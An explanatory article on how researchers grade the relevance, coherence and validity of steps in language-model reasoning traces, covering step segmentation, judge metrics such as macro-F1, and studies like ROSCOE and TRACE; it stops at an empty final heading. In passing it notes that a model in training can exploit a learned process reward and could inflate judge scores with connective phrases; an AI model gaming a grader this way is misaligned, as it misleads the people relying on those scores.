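# Judging the relevance and coherence of reasoning steps, and why automatic judges find it hard

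## Reasoning steps and the ways of grading them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. They tend to do better on problems that take several inferences when they write out their working first. The written steps between the question and the final answer form a *trace*, and researchers increasingly grade the trace as well as the answer. Two of the qualities they grade are relevance (roughly, whether a step bears on the question) and coherence (roughly, whether it follows from the steps before it). *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (Do, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) found that in competition mathematics, automatic judges generally matched human graders less well on these two qualities than on correctness.

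Take a small problem. A baker makes 48 rolls, sells three quarters of them at 2 dollars each and pays 15 dollars for flour. What is the profit? A model might write:

1. Three quarters of 48 is 36, so the baker sells 36 rolls.
2. 36 rolls at 2 dollars each bring in 72 dollars.
3. 72 − 15 = 57, so the profit is 57 dollars.

Each numbered line is a *step*. *Final-answer correctness* measures only whether the last line matches the known answer, 57. Most training and testing relies on it because a short program can make that comparison. But a correct final answer is weak evidence that the earlier steps are correct. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts look for the first error in 3,400 model-written solutions. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained a faulty step on grade-school problems, and 51.8% did on the hardest set, which was drawn from olympiads.

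Expert grading is slow. Labeling 1,860 steps of olympiad-level mathematics for *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) took more than 500 hours of human work, or over 16 minutes per step. This slowness has led to interest in automatic graders, which come in two main kinds. A *model judge* is a general language model prompted to grade another model's trace. It may have to pass or fail the whole trace, identify the first bad step, or grade a single step given the question and the earlier steps. A *process reward model* is trained to give each step a numeric score, usually without an explanation. The distinction has recently become less clear because some trained graders now write out an analysis before giving a verdict.

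Developers want step grades partly to choose training data. In a common method, a model writes many solutions and is trained further on those with the right answer. This method cannot rank the right-answer solutions against each other. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) added a step grader and kept the right-answer solution with the best average step score. The resulting model averaged 63.0% on two mathematics test sets, a modest gain over the 60.9% achieved by selecting on the final answer alone.

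Step grades can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. An outcome reward is one number for the whole trace, typically 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, while a process reward is a number for each step. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that outcome rewards are hard to game but don't show which step helped, while process rewards do show this but come from a learned model, which can be biased and which the model in training can learn to exploit.

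Grading steps also helps find errors. In *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a panel of models graded 1,920 competition-mathematics traces, and the model that wrote them was asked to retry the 877 that the panel had flagged. Retries succeeded 76.2% of the time when the prompt described what had gone wrong and how badly, and 71.2% when it only gave the location of the bad steps. The need for step grading is more basic for proofs, because a proof often has no short final answer that a program could check.

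### Where one step ends and the next begins

The steps in the baker's trace were already numbered, but most traces don't number their steps. Without numbering, "three quarters of 48 is 36, and at 2 dollars each that makes 72" could count as one step or two. *TRACES* (2026) reviewed the methods in use and found no consensus on what a reasoning step is.

The usual rule starts a new step at every blank line. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes this as a commonly accepted default but notes that direct tests of it remain limited. The rule is easy to apply, and models often leave a blank line where a thought ends, but they also leave blank lines elsewhere. In a trace that Xiong and colleagues print, the words "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" are one step and the equation they introduce is the next. A judge must then grade a phrase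 that makes no claim, followed by an equation without its explanation.

Splitting at blank lines also makes the step count depend on how each model formats its output. Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, told four models to put each step on its own line but then split their traces at blank lines, a mismatch that Cochran reports as a defect of the protocol. The median trace from Mistral-7B had 2 steps when split at blank lines and 8 when split at every line break; for Qwen2.5-7B the medians were 7 and 25. The study could not use traces with fewer than two usable steps, so it lost 14.0% of the grade-school problems for Mistral and none for a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

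Splitting a trace at every sentence removes some of that dependence but creates more units to grade. On a sample of 100 long traces, *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that splitting by sentence instead of by paragraph raised the average from 111.7 to 182.3 units per trace. It also found that 89.0% of sentences contained a single kind of mental activity, such as deriving a result or organizing information, compared with 73.2% of paragraphs. But a mathematical inference often runs over several sentences, so a judge that sees one sentence at a time may see only part of the inference.

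A third option is to have a model divide the solution into steps. Zheng and colleagues replaced every line break with a space and had a large Qwen model insert paragraph breaks where the logic seemed to shift. The model altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of solutions, and they discarded any whose final answer had changed. Wang and colleagues argue that a model divides long traces differently on each run and may rewrite the text, so they split mechanically at blank lines that follow a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. Xiong and colleagues trained the model that writes the trace to mark its own steps, each with a single purpose. The average number of steps fell from 9.6 to 6.0 for their smaller model, with no loss of accuracy on a standard mathematics test.

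*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) takes a dissenting view and treats any run of consecutive tokens as a valid step, on the hypothesis that a process reward model can learn without meaningful boundaries. That may well be true for a model that only estimates whether a partial solution is heading toward the right answer, but it is harder to see how anyone could grade half a sentence for relevance or coherence.

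How a trace is divided into steps changes its score, even when the text stays the same. Suppose the baker's trace has four sentences and one is false. If each sentence is a step, three quarters of the steps are good. If the sentences are merged in pairs, only half are good, because the pair containing the false sentence counts as bad. When a trace passes only if all its steps pass, finer division gives the judge more chances to reject a good trace by mistake. A judge that wrongly rejects one good step in twenty, independently each time, will pass a flawless six-step trace about 74% of the time and a flawless ten-step trace about 60% of the time.

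The way traces are divided into steps can also affect how well a trained judge performs. Xiong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small judge, then tested it on finding the first error in Zheng and colleagues' solutions. The judge scored 32.4 out of 100 when trained on traces divided at blank lines and 36.1 when trained with the model's own divisions. Under ordinary supervised training, the two ways of dividing traces gave similar scores, 27.5 and 27.2. These results come from one small model, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown. Still, readers need to know how researchers divided the traces to make sense of a figure such as "90% of steps were coherent".

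### Grading the baker's trace

The three-step solution above is sound in every respect. Step 1 uses numbers from the question to calculate something the answer requires. Step 2 uses the 36 from step 1, step 3 uses the 72 from step 2, and all the arithmetic is correct. The interesting cases come from introducing one kind of flaw at a time.

The solution could also include the line "48 is divisible by 6." This is true and uses a number from the question, but it is irrelevant because no part of the solution needs it. A grader who looks only for errors will pass it.

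If the trace opens with "72 − 15 = 57," it uses the 72 before any step has produced it. The subtraction is correct and the problem needs it, but the step is incoherent at that point in the trace, though the same words would be fine as step 3. Some readers would accept it anyway because they had done the multiplication in their heads.

Step 1 could instead read "three quarters of 48 is 34." This is false, but it is still relevant and coherent because it calculates the right quantity, at the right point, from the right number. The error carries into the next two steps, 34 × 2 = 68 and 68 − 15 = 53. Graders have to decide how to mark these steps, since their arithmetic is correct but they rely on a wrong number. Pandit and colleagues mark any step wrong if it derives from an earlier mistake, as a strict olympiad marker would. Zheng and colleagues avoid the question by asking only for the first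 error.

The last case is a problem for anyone who checks only final answers. "Three quarters of 48 is 32. 32 times 2 is 72. 72 − 15 = 57." The first two steps are false, but their errors cancel, so the trace gets full marks for final-answer correctness. Graded for truth line by line, it has one good step in three, or none under the strict rule. It also fails under a *solution-level label*, which is positive only if every step passes and can be much stricter than the average step grade. Of the 72 olympiad solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, that Pandit and colleagues kept, only 4 were correct throughout, although more than half of the individual steps were correct.

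### Four criteria

Researchers use many terms for these failings, including factuality, faithfulness, hallucination and redundancy, and often use one term in two senses. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) sorts these terms into four categories.

| Criterion | What it asks of a step | A step about the baker that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Does it fit the facts given in the question? | "The baker pays 20 dollars for flour." |
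| Validity | Is it free of error? | "Three quarters of 48 is 34." |
| Coherence | Do the earlier steps supply what it relies on? | "72 − 15 = 57," as the opening line |
| Utility | Does it help to reach the correct final answer? | "48 is divisible by 6." |

The four criteria have separate definitions, but one step can fail several of them at once. For example, a step that misreads the price of flour will also make the answer wrong. Validity and coherence are the easiest to confuse. By Lee and Hockenmaier's account, the premature subtraction is still valid because a reader could eventually deduce it from the question, so it fails only on coherence. They also regard coherence as more subjective than the other three, since people disagree about which small steps a writer may leave out.

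Relevance is not on the list, but Lee and Hockenmaier place irrelevance next to lack of informativeness, which they connect with utility. Do and colleagues require a relevant step to be well grounded in the question and to address a necessary part of the solution, so their definition combines groundedness and utility. Two graders may therefore mark the same step "irrelevant" for different reasons, one because it seems to misread the question and the other because it doesn't seem to advance the solution.

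### Scoring the judge

The standard way to evaluate an automatic judge is to compare its labels with human labels, which serve as the reference even though people do not always agree on them. *Accuracy* is the share of steps to which the judge and the human graders give the same label.

Accuracy is a misleading measure of a judge when most steps are good, as they often are. A judge that always answers "good" has an accuracy equal to the share of good steps, so if nine steps in ten are good, it scores 0.90 even if it never reads them. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020) uses the common name for this problem, the accuracy paradox.

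*Macro-F1* is one remedy. For each label, precision is the share of the judge's uses of the label that are right, and recall is the share of the steps deserving the label that receive it. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 for good steps and the F1 for bad steps, so rare bad steps count as much as common good ones. On good steps, the always-yes judge has precision *p* and recall 1, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). It identifies no bad steps, so its F1 on them is 0. Its macro-F1 is therefore *p*/(1 + *p*), which is 0.47 at *p* = 0.9 and can never exceed 0.5.

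Some papers instead compute macro-F1 by averaging precision and recall over the labels, then taking the harmonic mean of the two averages. The two formulas give the same score for the always-yes judge, but *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) shows that they can rank the same classifiers in different orders.

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of good steps that the judge accepts and the share of bad steps that it rejects. The always-yes judge gets 1 on the first and 0 on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5 whatever the value of *p*. Pandit and colleagues also report what they call balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the same two shares. Despite its name, it is not macro-F1, and it gives lopsided judges much lower scores than macro-F1 does. The table gives all four measures for the always-yes judge, first with 58% good steps, as in Pandit and colleagues' data, and then with 90%.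 The last row is for a judge that tosses a fair coin.

| Judge | Share of good steps | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "good" | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always "good" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Macro-F1 reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a judge that always answers yes still scores higher than a coin flip. A macro-F1 in the high forties may come from a judge that doesn't assess the steps at all, and readers need to know the share of good steps to tell.

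Real judges come close to always saying yes. Do and colleagues had Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, grade the relevance of steps in grade-school problems with the whole trace in view. Its accuracy was 0.896, but its macro-F1 was 0.523, only a little better than the 0.473 that an always-yes judge with the same accuracy would get. On the olympiad problems of Pandit and colleagues, GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 56.2% and a balanced F1 of 24.7%. Together, these figures imply that it accepted about 98% of the good steps and caught about 14% of the bad ones. Weaker judges in that test were even more lenient, passing nearly every step.

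Training can make a judge too ready to accept steps. Xiong and colleagues normally trained their judge on equal numbers of good and bad examples. When they kept the surplus of good examples, the larger judge's score at finding first errors fell from 60.5 to 47.9. It became better at accepting sound steps but much worse at noticing faulty ones.

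## Relevance and coherence as qualities of their own

A grader who checks the baker's trace only for false statements will pass "48 is divisible by 6", and may also pass a subtraction that comes before the multiplication it depends on. Separate scores for relevance and coherence would catch both. Catching them might not justify the extra labeling, since a true but useless remark does a reader little harm. The stronger argument is that relevance and coherence affect how well a model learns to reason, perhaps more than the truth of each step does. Experiments on prompts provided the first evidence of this effect.

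### Damaged worked examples

In 2022, people usually got a model to reason in steps by chain-of-thought prompting, which meant putting a few problems with worked solutions in the prompt before the new problem. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022; not the team behind *Reasoning Jury*) damaged the worked solutions to find out which features mattered. They distinguished the numbers in a solution (or the named entities, in factual questions) from the words around them. Numbers were relevant if they came from the question, and words if they concerned the same people and things as the question and pointed toward what it asked. Either part was coherent if it came in the right order, with no step relying on a later one.

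One of their eight arithmetic examples concerned Leah, who has 32 chocolates, and her sister, who has 42. They eat 35, and the question is how many are left. The intact solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The damaged versions went as follows:

- **Invalid:** The sister has 42 − 32 = 10 more chocolates than Leah, 10 + 35 = 45, and 45 − 6 = 39. The 6 comes from nowhere, but the solution still uses Leah's numbers and each line picks up from the one before.
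- **Incoherent:** The equations and phrases are the original ones in a shuffled order, so the sisters eat 74 chocolates before the solution has said how many they had.
- **Irrelevant:** The solution is about someone called Patricia who is growing her hair, and it uses new numbers.

The researchers then tested InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, on 800 grade-school problems from the GSM8K dataset. They repeated the test on a later version of that model and on Google's Flan-PaLM. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

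| Worked examples in the prompt | InstructGPT | Later version | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, no steps | 15.4 | 15.2 | 21.8 |
| Intact steps | 48.5 | 54.5 | 63.8 |
| Invalid steps | 39.5 | 51.5 | 64.4 |
| Incoherent steps | 23.1 | 31.0 | 64.2 |
| Irrelevant steps | 11.0 | 16.2 | 64.5 |

Examples with invalid reasoning lowered InstructGPT's score by 9 points but kept nearly three quarters of the benefit of showing steps. Incoherent examples lowered the score by 25 points, and irrelevant ones made it lower than when the model was shown no steps. Wang and colleagues read 20 outputs produced with the irrelevant examples. In 15 of them, the model's own reasoning was also unrelated to the question, and was often about stock topics such as cats and dogs.

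Comparing the invalid and irrelevant rows isn't quite fair, because the invalid solutions end in the right answer and the irrelevant ones, which use new numbers, don't. A further test removed that difference by changing only the words and keeping the numbers. In the new example, Patricia needed 32 + 42 = 74 inches of hair before the cut, had 35, and so had to grow 39 more. The reasoning is sound and the answer matches Leah's, but the subject is wrong. With examples like this, InstructGPT solved 32.8% of the problems, compared with 39.5% when the examples used invalid reasoning about the chocolates in the question. That gap is hard to explain if validity is all that matters in a step.

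The Flan-PaLM results limit this finding, though. Google had already trained that model to write out steps for such problems, and damaging the examples made no real difference to its performance. Wang and colleagues concluded that the examples mostly showed the model what form its output should take, and that the ability to reason came from earlier training. So the experiment is about how to steer a model that doesn't yet reason in steps by default. Current models do this without examples. Also, nobody in the experiment graded traces for relevance or coherence, or tested whether such grades were useful.

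Training data provides a closer parallel for current models. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 4,618 long traces from a stronger reasoning model, either intact or damaged in various ways. Before training, the model averaged 56.7% on four mathematics tests. Training on intact traces raised this to 66.3%, and training on traces that all reached a wrong answer still raised it to 63.1%. Even with 70% of the digits replaced at random, which produces statements like "1 + 1 = 3", the average was 62.0%. But when all the steps were shuffled, the average was 56.1%, no better than before training. Truth still mattered in the extreme case, as randomizing every digit reduced the average to 2.7%.

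Order seems to matter much less to a model that only has to read a finished trace. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports that shuffling the lines of a trace lowered accuracy by less than half a point when a model used the trace to answer. Removing every letter from mathematical traces lowered it by only 1.3 points. A finished trace often contains its result somewhere, so the model may only need to find it. These results don't contradict those of Li and colleagues, but they suggest that coherence matters much more while a model is learning or producing a solution than once the solution exists.

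### Measuring relevance by text similarity

Wang and colleagues destroyed relevance on purpose, so they had no need to measure it. Measuring it in traces that models had written themselves was the aim of Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, a set of 18 automatic scores. The central one compares each step with the question. A small language model converts every sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that sentences with similar meanings have lists pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two lists is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For a step *h*ᵢ and a question with sentences *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the alignment is

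align(*h*ᵢ → *s*) = [1 + maxⱼ cos(*h*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ)] / 2.

The formula takes the highest cosine similarity between the step and any sentence in the question, then rescales it to lie between 0 and 1. If a step about the baker had a cosine of 0.6 with one sentence of the question and 0.2 with the other, its alignment would be (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.8. The paper calls the average over all steps the trace's faithfulness. This score should fall when steps are vague, irrelevant or based on a misreading.

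Two other scores measure contradiction, using a model trained to estimate the probability that one sentence contradicts another. Self-consistency is 1 minus the highest such probability between any two steps, and source-consistency is 1 minus the highest between any step and any sentence of the question. Because both use the highest probability instead of the average, one clear contradiction is enough to give a trace a low score.

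Do and colleagues criticize ROSCOE for relying on comparisons with a reference solution, which penalizes valid solutions that take another route. Seven of the 18 scores rely on a reference, while the other eleven, including the three above, need only the question and the trace. The seven include the scores for redundant steps and for missing ones. Both need a reference because similarity to the question can suggest that a step is on topic but can't show that the solution needs it. Golovneva and colleagues detect a redundant step by its low similarity to everything in a known solution.

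A step that copies a sentence of the question word for word has a cosine of 1 with it and gets a perfect alignment score, though it adds nothing. In the baker's trace, the line "72 − 15 = 57" is indispensable but shares only the number 15 with the question. Automatic scores can also miss failures of coherence. The faithfulness score is an average over steps, so reordering the steps doesn't change it. Self-consistency checks only for contradictions, so it won't catch a premature subtraction that contradicts nothing but doesn't follow from the earlier steps.

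Golovneva and colleagues tested the scores with Somers' D, a measure of association that is 0 when a score is unrelated to which traces are flawed and 1 when it ranks all the flawed traces below all the sound ones. On six sets of traces into which they had inserted errors by rule, the alignment family reached between 0.76 and 1.00. On five sets where experts had marked errors in model-written traces, it reached between 0.34 and 0.58, with 0.39 on GSM8K. Each figure is the best result over several kinds of error, so it overstates overall performance. Errors inserted by rule, such as a duplicated step, change the wording in detectable ways that natural errors often don't.

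The same score could also mean different things in different datasets. A cut-off of about 0.95 separated traces with repeated steps from clean ones in one dataset, but would have flagged nearly every trace in another. Similarity scores are still used, probably because they take little compute. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a method for grading models that reason about audio, measures coherence by how similar the sentence embeddings of consecutive steps are. A step that only repeats the previous one would score very high on that measure, and the method uses a separate score to detect empty or repetitive content.

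### Definitions from the mathematics classroom

By 2025, a general language model could judge a step directly, so researchers no longer had to reduce relevance to similarity, but they did have to specify the criteria. Do and colleagues took theirs from mathematics teaching, where teachers commonly grade the working as well as the answer. They point to scoring rubrics in American schools that cover how a student interprets the problem, plans a solution and justifies the result. From these they derived their tests of relevance and coherence. A step is relevant if it is grounded in the question and necessary to the solution, and coherent if it follows logically from the preceding steps, so that together they form a consistent chain.

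Both definitions are stricter than those of Wang and colleagues. In the 2022 experiment, a solution was relevant if it used the question's numbers and topic, so "48 is divisible by 6" would have passed. It fails under the newer definition because the solution doesn't need it. Coherence used to mean that steps were in the correct order, and now means that a step follows from earlier ones. The invalid Leah solution was coherent in the old sense, but a strict grader would now mark its unexplained 6 as incoherent. The newer definitions are also less independent of correctness, since a step that doesn't follow from earlier ones is often also an error.

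Do and colleagues also draw an analogy with teaching. Students improve by understanding how a solution works or fails, not merely by learning whether the answer was right, and models might benefit from similarly detailed evaluation. The analogy is suggestive but loose, because students read and think about a teacher's comments, while training on filtered data gives a model fewer bad examples and no comments. The case for detailed evaluation therefore has to rest on measurements.

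MRa-GSM8K and MRa-MATH are two benchmarks for judging relevance and coherence, the first built from grade-school problems and the second from competition problems. Each contains 100 solutions written by models specialized in mathematics, sampled so that half had no errors and half had at least one. The solutions and their correctness labels came from two existing datasets. The competition dataset came from *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, which had graded steps for validity and redundancy. All the competition solutions reach the right final answer, even those with errors.

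Six people with experience in teaching mathematics, hired through the freelance platform Upwork, provided the new labels. Three of them labeled every step in one benchmark and three labeled the other, answering yes or no for relevance and for coherence. Do and colleagues then labeled each solution as a whole for both qualities. Afterwards they asked the six whether separate grades gave meaningful insight into the quality of the reasoning. Five agreed and one was neutral, though they may not have been impartial after spending days assigning such grades.

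The labels for relevance and coherence did not simply track correctness. Most error-free solutions passed on both qualities, but so did a substantial share of the solutions with a false step, which would not happen if the two qualities only measured correctness. Among flawed solutions to grade-school problems, those that passed on both reached the right answer 52% of the time, against 24% for the rest. However, this evidence comes from 100 solutions per benchmark, written by models that were already dated in 2025. Their traces were short and direct, while current reasoning models write long ones in which they try an approach, abandon it and start again.

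### Does asking for them help?

Do and colleagues then tested whether the two qualities could improve a model's results. In the simplest test, they changed only the system prompt. They gave two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a prompt that defined relevance and coherence and asked for both at every step. As a control, they also tried a prompt that asked only for correctness. The test problems came from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. The prompt that asked for relevance and coherence raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 points over the standard prompt.

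That gain is too small to be strong evidence. AIME has 30 problems a year, so with two models, two years and three runs of each, every prompt had 360 attempts, and 1.1 points is about four more right answers. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each and found that scores on small tests like this one had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. Even at 5 points, the difference between two averages of 12 runs has a standard error of about 2 points (5 × √(2/12)), nearly twice the reported gain. In the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), one of the two models, the DeepSeek one, ranged from 30% to 70% across repeated runs on the 2025 problems.

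Do and colleagues also checked whether the traces themselves had improved. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model judged each step, seeing only the question and the steps before it. The share of DeepSeek traces in which it judged every step relevant rose from 60.0% to 76.7% on the 2024 problems and from 73.3% to 86.7% on the 2025 problems. For QwQ, relevance and coherence both rose on the 2024 problems, but each fell slightly on the 2025 problems, from 90.0% to 86.7%. The DeepSeek gains are larger than the gain in accuracy, but they are also easier to produce, because the prompt defined relevance and coherence for the model and the judge applied the same definitions. A model could raise its score by adding phrases that state how each step connects to the problem. Human graders could have ruled this out, but they labeled only the benchmark solutions.

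The second test used the scores to choose training data, and its results are more persuasive. The baseline was s1K, a set of 1,000 problems with solutions that other researchers had picked for difficulty, diversity and quality. In one version, Do and colleagues deleted low-scoring steps from a later edition of s1K with traces by DeepSeek-R1. In the other, they selected 1,000 solutions in which every step passed on both relevance and coherence, drawing on the same pool of 159,000 as the original s1K. They trained models of three sizes and tested them on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and AIME 2024. Both versions beat random selection and the s1K selections throughout, and choosing whole solutions worked better than deleting steps.

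The table compares the original s1K with the 1,000 whole solutions the judge chose. The last two columns give the percentage of the trained model's traces in which every step passed.

| Model size (parameters) | Right answers | Coherent traces | Relevant traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 16.7 → 18.9 | 30.0 → 36.7 | 36.7 → 42.2 |
| 8 billion | 18.9 → 24.4 | 40.0 → 41.1 | 47.8 → 45.6 |
| 32 billion | 30.0 → 36.7 | 46.7 → 53.3 | 46.7 → 60.0 |

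Every figure is a whole number of ninetieths, as expected from three runs of a 30-problem exam, so the accuracy gains are two, five and six extra correct answers out of 90. None of these would mean much alone, but the direction was the same at all three sizes and on the two larger tests, which is harder to explain by chance.

It is less clear that relevance and coherence were responsible. The same kind of judge chose the training data and graded the resulting traces, so a model that had learned the judge's preferences would score well whatever those preferences were. Even so, the middle-sized model's relevance score fell while its accuracy rose by more than five points. The filter was compared only with random choice and the s1K criteria. Comparing it with a filter that selects solutions in which the same judge finds every step *correct* would have shown whether the two new qualities add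 anything to an ordinary check for errors. Length may also have contributed, because a filter that requires every step to pass will tend to favor solutions with fewer steps, which may be easier for a small model to learn from.

### Newer scores

Other researchers have since made similar divisions. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) puts staying on target and moving smoothly between steps under one heading, and contradictions, unsupported claims and wrong arithmetic under another. It scores wasted effort separately. According to the paper's lay summary, the method first turns the trace into a directed graph. This suits long traces, where a step may continue a line of thought from much earlier. A judge who expected each step to follow from the one just before it would mark good reasoning of this kind as incoherent.

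Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*, dispense with a judge's overall impression and look at the form of the argument. (Their method is unrelated to the similarly named *TRACES*.) A small classifier gives each sentence one or more of eight labels. Six come from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of argument: claim, evidence, warrant (the link from evidence to claim), backing, qualifier and rebuttal. The other two, monitoring and evaluation, come from psychological work on how people supervise their own thinking. The score is

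TRACE = 0.7 × *V* + 0.3 × *C*.

*V* measures how closely each sentence's labels match a list of approved combinations, averaged over the sentences. A plain claim gets 1, while a claim with a hedge attached gets 0.5. *C* measures coherence between neighboring sentences:

*C* = ½ × [(good transitions − bad transitions) / all transitions + 1].

Moving from evidence to a claim counts as a good transition, and moving from monitoring to a qualifier counts as a bad one because it suggests growing hesitation. With four good transitions, one bad and five neutral, *C* is ½ × (3/10 + 1) = 0.65.

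Kim and Yang validated their score more widely than Do and colleagues did theirs. Three researchers labeled 400 sentences by hand, and the classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.666 against their labels. It was weakest on warrants, at 0.547, which matters because the score is meant to measure whether conclusions follow. Across seven models and 39 benchmarks, a model's average score on a benchmark had a correlation of 0.74 with its accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The correlations for trace length and fluency were −0.15 and 0.22.

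Much of that correlation could come from difficulty. Models hesitate more and give more wrong answers on hard benchmarks, so hesitation would track accuracy even if it had nothing to do with whether a given solution was sound. Comparing models on the same benchmark is a better test, and the score can fail it badly. On AIME, DeepSeek-R1 got 92% right and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 32%, yet their average TRACE scores were 0.581 and 0.582. On a separate set of mathematics prompts, ranking by the score gave the same winner as a GPT-4.1 judge in 64% of comparisons between two models, where guessing would give 50%.

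The best evidence for TRACE comes from using it as a reward. Kim and Yang trained a small model on GSM8K with reinforcement learning. Rewarding right answers and longer traces raised its accuracy from 74.8% to 77.9%, and adding the TRACE score to the reward raised it to 84.7%. The GSM8K test has 1,319 problems, so the extra 6.8 points are about 90 problems, compared with only a handful on AIME. The extra gain was 2 points on science questions outside the training data. These gains call for caution because the small model is a Qwen model, and *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) warns that even a random training signal can raise the scores of Qwen models. A run with a meaningless score in place of TRACE would show whether TRACE itself produced the extra gain.

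TRACE captures at most one of the two qualities. The classifier labels each sentence separately and the formula uses only those labels, so the method never compares the trace with the question. A well-argued solution to the wrong problem would score as highly as one to the right problem. The method also doesn't check facts, and Kim and Yang acknowledge that fluent reasoning from a false premise gets a high score.

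A model judge can rate all these qualities at once, but it may not distinguish between them. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o-mini rate whole traces from 1 to 5 on four qualities adapted from Lee and Hockenmaier's survey, then averaged the ratings over the traces in which the writing model was most confident. The resulting score can separate models that accuracy can't. Two models that each solved 63.6% of a competition-mathematics set differed by 16.5 points out of 100. To check the judge, ten people rated 500 samples, and its ratings were within one point of theirs 78% of the time. That is a fairly loose standard on a five-point scale, because two sets of random ratings would be that close 52% of the time. The rank correlation of 0.73 between the judge's ratings and the people's is more informative.

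The ratings for coherence, utility and faithfulness (here meaning internal consistency) were strongly correlated, at 0.90 to 0.98. Ratings for the fourth quality, grounding in the facts of the question, were less closely correlated with the others, at 0.35 to 0.61. Pathak and colleagues had shown the judge the correct answer, so it may have lowered all of a trace's ratings when the trace's answer was wrong. Grading each step without the answer might separate the qualities better. But if the pattern is real, it fits poorly with Do and colleagues' definition of relevance, which combines grounding with usefulness, because the utility ratings were much closer to those for coherence than to those for grounding.

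## Validity as the standard for a good step

In the ratings that Pathak and colleagues collected, coherence, utility and consistency were so closely correlated that one standard might replace them. The obvious candidate is validity. On this view, a good step needs only to be correct and justified. A gap in the argument is a missing justification, so coherence is part of validity. An irrelevant remark is merely redundant, since it wastes space without damaging the reasoning.

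### The case for validity

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues that a correct benchmark answer does not show whether a model worked the problem out, because the model could also have recalled a problem it had seen or picked up on an association in the wording. The paper defines reasoning as a search for a chain of intermediate ideas that connects the question to the answer, so evidence of reasoning has to come from the chain. It calls a trace valid when its steps are correct under the rules of the domain and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. Validity differs from faithfulness, which the paper uses to mean that the trace reflects what the model actually relied on, even if the trace is wrong.

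Where possible, they want mechanical checks, such as redoing the arithmetic, running a proof checker, or replaying the calls a model made to its tools. They accept a model judge with a rubric as a fallback but treat its verdicts as weaker evidence. Each step *t* of trace *j* gets a value *v* of 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails. For *N* traces, where trace *j* has *T*ⱼ steps, they propose two summary figures:

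step validity rate = (1/*N*) Σⱼ (1/*T*ⱼ) Σₜ *v*ⱼₜ

verified solution rate = (1/*N*) Σⱼ Πₜ *v*ⱼₜ

The step validity rate is the average share of good steps per trace. The verified solution rate multiplies the step values within each trace, so one bad step reduces that trace's score to 0, as with a solution-level label. Suppose we score two traces about the baker, the sound one and the one that opens with "three quarters of 48 is 34". If the check covers only the arithmetic on each line, two of the second trace's three steps pass. The step validity rate is then (1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83, and the verified solution rate is (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. Adding three true remarks that don't help solve the problem to the flawed trace would raise the step validity rate to 0.92 but leave the verified solution rate at 0.5.

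There is a good argument for leaving relevance out of the definition. In deductive reasoning, adding a true statement can't make a sound argument unsound, because the conclusion still follows from the original premises. Irrelevant steps do take extra time, though. The trimming method in *Valid Necessary* (Lee and Yu, 2026) cut the number of tokens in reasoning traces by 31–53% on three benchmarks without lowering accuracy. Nwadike and colleagues measure this inefficiency separately from validity. They propose stopping the model at several token budgets and averaging its accuracy over them, which rewards a model that reaches the answer early.

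Coherence is harder to leave out, but someone who judges steps by validity can count it as part of validity, because a step follows from the earlier ones if they justify it. Lee and Hockenmaier note that existing work often treats coherence as a subtype of validity. Grading coherence separately may also mislead. Sun, Zuo and colleagues warn in *FACT-E* that a model evaluating its own reasoning may confidently judge it coherent even when one step doesn't imply the next. They make controlled changes to the reasoning to test whether one step depends on another.

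### Entailment and correctness

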